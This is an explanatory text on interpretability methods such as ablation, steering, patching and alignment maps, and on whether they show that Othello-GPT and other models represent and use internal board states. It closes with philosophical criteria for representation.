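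*Patching* copies activations from a network's run on one input into its run on another. Suppose a network labels apples as edible or not. A researcher runs it on a ripe apple and an unripe one, then copies a few units' activations from the ripe run into the unripe run. If the network now labels the unripe apple edible, those units carried something that changed the answer. The earlier study of step-by-step reasoning used patching to recover the answer by copying internal states into another run.

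*Stitching* joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, and measures how well the hybrid does the task. If the second network's ripeness unit responds three times as strongly as the first's, the connecting layer only has to multiply the first's response by three. Success shows that the first network's activations contain the information that the second network's later layers require, but not that the first network uses it. An elaborate connecting layer could do much of the task itself. A simple one avoids that problem, but it could still undo a reorganisation of neurons like the one Bertram and colleagues' similarity scores missed.

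| Method | What a positive result shows | Closest brain experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output depended on what was removed | Damaging or silencing an area |
| Steering | Activity along the direction can change the output | Stimulating an area with current |
| Patching | The copied part can switch the output between two answers | Reactivating the place cells for another location |
| Stitching | Another network can use the activations after a conversion | None |

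A trained network's connections stay fixed during a test, so it can't relearn a task the way the monkey with damage to area MT did. But later layers can still compensate within a single run, as they do in one well-studied model.

### A board inside a model trained on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers of 512 units, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves, without the rules or the state of the board.

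The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Its error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, as Lee and colleagues describe in their account of the Othello work, but a probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% of tiles wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so activations that merely preserved the moves were not enough for it to compute the board.

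To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed one tile at a time. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched a board with, say, a black disc in place of a white one. They then let the model compute the next layer and made the same edit there, continuing to the last layer. They had to repeat the edit because the next layer could restore the original disc, partly by drawing on activations from earlier moves that the edit had not touched. Further edits stopped the original disc from being restored.

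If the altered board had ten legal moves, the researchers took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves in that list plus the legal moves missing from it. A list with nine legal moves and one illegal one therefore had two errors. Across 1,000 positions, the unedited model averaged 2.68 errors against the altered boards, and the edited model averaged 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have copied its answers for these boards from training games, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from something like the state of each tile.

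Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler edit using the more successful kind of linear probe, which classifies each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. To change a tile, they added the probe's direction for the new state at every layer.

| Change to the board | Errors without an edit | Errors with the nonlinear probe's edit | Errors after adding a direction |
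|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The original probe was complex enough that it might have computed part of the board itself. The success of the simple edit also resolves that concern.

### What later work changed

Probes could achieve some of their accuracy without information about how discs flip. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how accurately one could guess the board from who placed each disc, ignoring every flip. This baseline is right for 80% of tiles, compared with 74% for the linear black-or-white probe. When the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead, the baseline is right for 81% and the linear probe for 99%, so the model's activations reflect the flips.

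The model seems to assemble the board from many local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes one that applies when a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the error.

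They also ablated neurons that respond to patterns making a particular move legal. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the move's probability by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, it raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress the legal moves they respond to. Knowing what the neurons respond to would not have been enough to distinguish the two groups.

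Readers of the post questioned whether "heuristics" is the right contrast with an algorithm. A transformer can't feed its finished board state from one move into its calculation for the next, so any method it uses may look like many local checks. Later layers can still use a board state assembled from local rules.

It is less clear whether they always use it. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the full board and the legal moves each first became readable. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, most empty tiles are legal moves, so the model may be able to find them without using the full board. Yet editing the model's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions still changed its moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. For late positions, this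 shows that the represented board can control the moves, but not that it normally does so alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore goes too far for these positions when it concludes from such edits that the board state "causally determines the model's outputs".

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves stays low but rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A rough shortcut could explain the rise, though they did not test this. They also summarise earlier work on a version trained on championship games. That version could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board, so its response was not invariant to move order, in the sense used for neurons. When researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones,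 most of its games became invalid.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small sample, and checked how it labelled other games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and often different labels to games that reach different boards. Instead, the models tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves. This result is consistent with the editing experiments, because a model can use individual tiles to find the legal moves and still rely mainly on those moves when it learns a new task.

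### Newer and larger models

The Othello results extend beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned similar features of the board. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board, but the similarity doesn't show whether the models use the features they encode.

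*MetaOthello* (2026) tested whether models trained on more than one version of Othello's rules use the features found in them. The directions for the same tile under two versions were sometimes only moderately similar, but directions found under the classic rules could change the model's representation of the board under the other version about as accurately as that version's own directions. Comparing the directions alone would have understated how interchangeable the two representations were.

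Networks can also use representations of things that haven't happened yet. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the chess program Leela represents future best moves, and that its output in some positions depends on these representations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that represents a goal state in advance and uses this representation to shape the text leading up to the goal. These cases resemble place cells' representations of imagined routes, except that researchers can edit the representation of the future state and see whether the steps towards it change.

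These experiments are harder to score with ordinary text. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal on any altered board, but nobody can list every acceptable continuation of a conversation after researchers change what a model represents about its user.

### Edits that create abnormal states

Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for every unripe apple and 6 for every ripe one, and the network outputs "eat" when the activation is above 5. Ablating the unit sets its activation to 0, a value that no apple produces. The network then responds as if every apple were unripe, so the ablation supplies false information instead of removing information. Setting the activation to its average of 5 would be better, but no apple produces that value either.

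Now suppose the researcher steers the unit by adding 20. A later unit, which switches on only when the steered unit exceeds 15, will respond for the first time and force the output "eat". The output changes as predicted, but through a pathway the network never uses for real apples. A smaller edit that kept the steered unit within its normal range would avoid this problem.

Patching inserts only values that the network has produced, but it can still activate an unused pathway if the researcher copies just one direction. Suppose a network has two units. The first is 1 for ripe apples and 0 for unripe ones, and later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but the network would output "eat" if it rose above 0.4. The activations are (1, 0) for a ripe apple and (0, 0) for an unripe one. Copying only the part of the ripe apple's activations that lies along the direction (1, 1) changes the unripe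 apple's activations to (0.5, 0.5), and the network outputs "eat". Copying both units changes them to (1, 0), which doesn't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that patching along a direction can produce "interpretability illusions", and Wu and colleagues disputed their argument. In the apple case, a researcher can detect the problem by checking whether each unit involved varies with ripeness and also affects the output.

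The results on boards that no game can reach suggest that Othello-GPT can generalise, but they don't show that the edited activations were normal. Researchers usually edited several layers at once, which *MetaOthello* acknowledges may be more than necessary. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defends the practice by comparing the activations to scratch paper. Several layers build the board and several read from it, so controlling it may require more than one edit. Li and colleagues' edits had some effect at a single layer, which supports this defence.

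### When any algorithm fits any network

Researchers sometimes test a whole proposed algorithm instead of one feature. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind such tests. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have matching effects.

In one task, a network is given two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. One algorithm for this first works out whether each pair is equal, then compares the results. For the items A, A, B, C, only the first pair is equal, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, only the second pair is equal, so the answer is also "no". If the algorithm's result for the first pair is copied from the second example into the first, both pairs count as unequal and its answer becomes "yes". To test whether the network works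 the same way, a researcher copies the activations thought to represent that result and checks whether the network's answer also becomes "yes". The share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The relevant information may be spread across many units, so researchers first convert the activations into new variables with an *alignment map*. They train the map so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs, and they usually restrict it to rotations and reflections of the activations.

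Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.
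- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer. A complex enough map can identify the input from this pattern, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and insert activations that make the later layers produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

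Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Even when the language models had random weights, a complex map matched a simple algorithm for this task to them with 100% accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The complex map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training. The accuracy of linear maps also tracked the model's own accuracy more closely during the model's training, although it was sometimes higher. Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that causal tests are useless, and they advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think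 that the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

Powerful probes raise the same problem, and similar checks help. Researchers can apply the map to an untrained network, give it a control task, or test it on new kinds of input. The Othello edits hold up well by these standards. Adding one direction is about as simple as an edit can be, and the original method worked on boards that no game could produce. Both groups fitted probes to the board and used the moves only as a test, whereas an alignment map is fitted to the same kind of output that later counts as evidence for it.

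### Philosophers' criteria for language models

Philosophers have turned these methods into conditions for representation. Harding proposed three in 2023, which Yetman sets out. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to do a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. As a control for interventions, Harding also proposed checking that an edit to one property leaves the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, a change in behaviour might come from a different property stored in the same activations.

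Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature, but does not claim that all are necessary. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting the information must enable *robust* behaviour related to the feature, meaning that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

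The table applies both lists to Othello-GPT, together with Pohl and colleagues' four dimensions.

| Criterion | Evidence from Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| Information (Harding, Yetman); sensitivity (Pohl) | A linear probe identifies 99% of tiles, well above the baseline that ignores flips |
| Exploitability (Yetman) | A weighted sum is enough to read each tile |
| Robust behaviour (Yetman) | The model plays legally after an opening missing from its training |
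| Use (Harding); causal role (Yetman); functionality (Pohl) | Editing a tile changes the moves as the rules require |
| Possible misrepresentation (Harding) | An edited model plays for a board that differs from the real one |
| Invariance (Pohl) | The version trained on random games treats the same board alike after different openings; the championship version does not |
| Specificity (Pohl) | Unclear, since the activations also carry which discs have just flipped and how far the game has gone |

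The edits also nearly satisfy Harding's control. Li and colleagues aimed to change one tile and leave the rest of the board unchanged. If the other tiles had changed much, the edited model would have made far more than 0.12 errors.

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which Yetman considers too narrow. A map of Toronto, for example, should help explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just how they make one journey. The Othello evidence is excellent for the task of predicting legal moves but weaker by Yetman's standard, because Vafa and colleagues found that models adapted to other tasks relied on the board less than one would expect.

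Yetman also rejects the requirement of possible misrepresentation, because accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A driver who stays on the highways does equally well with a map that gets only the highways right, and someone who reads an accurate map upside down gets lost. But neither example shows that something that could never be wrong would still be a map, which is what Harding's condition denies.

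### What full access leaves open

When researchers have complete access to a network, experiments can answer most questions about whether it uses a feature. They can also rule out some accounts of what the feature represents. Nanda and colleagues labelled discs "mine" by treating black as the current player on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. But a player with no legal move has to pass, so the opponent plays twice in a row, once on an odd-numbered move and once on an even-numbered one. Games with a pass could therefore show whether the model's representation follows the player about to move or just the move number.

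Other descriptions of a feature are always true in the same cases. The list of moves completely determines the board, so any state that carries information about a tile carries exactly the same information about a pattern in the list. For example, "There is a disc of mine on E6" and "the moves so far have the pattern that puts my disc on E6" are true in the same games. An edit that makes the model play as if the disc were there is consistent with both descriptions. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text.

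On some theories of content, what a state in the model represents depends on what caused that state during learning. A program generated the 20 million random games without a physical board, while the championship games came from matches between people. If training on each set had happened to produce identical networks, every probe and every edit would give the same results in both. On these theories, the network trained on championship games could still represent discs on boards, and the other the state of a program. On the view that content depends only on how a network works, both would represent the same thing. No measurement inside either network could settle the disagreement.
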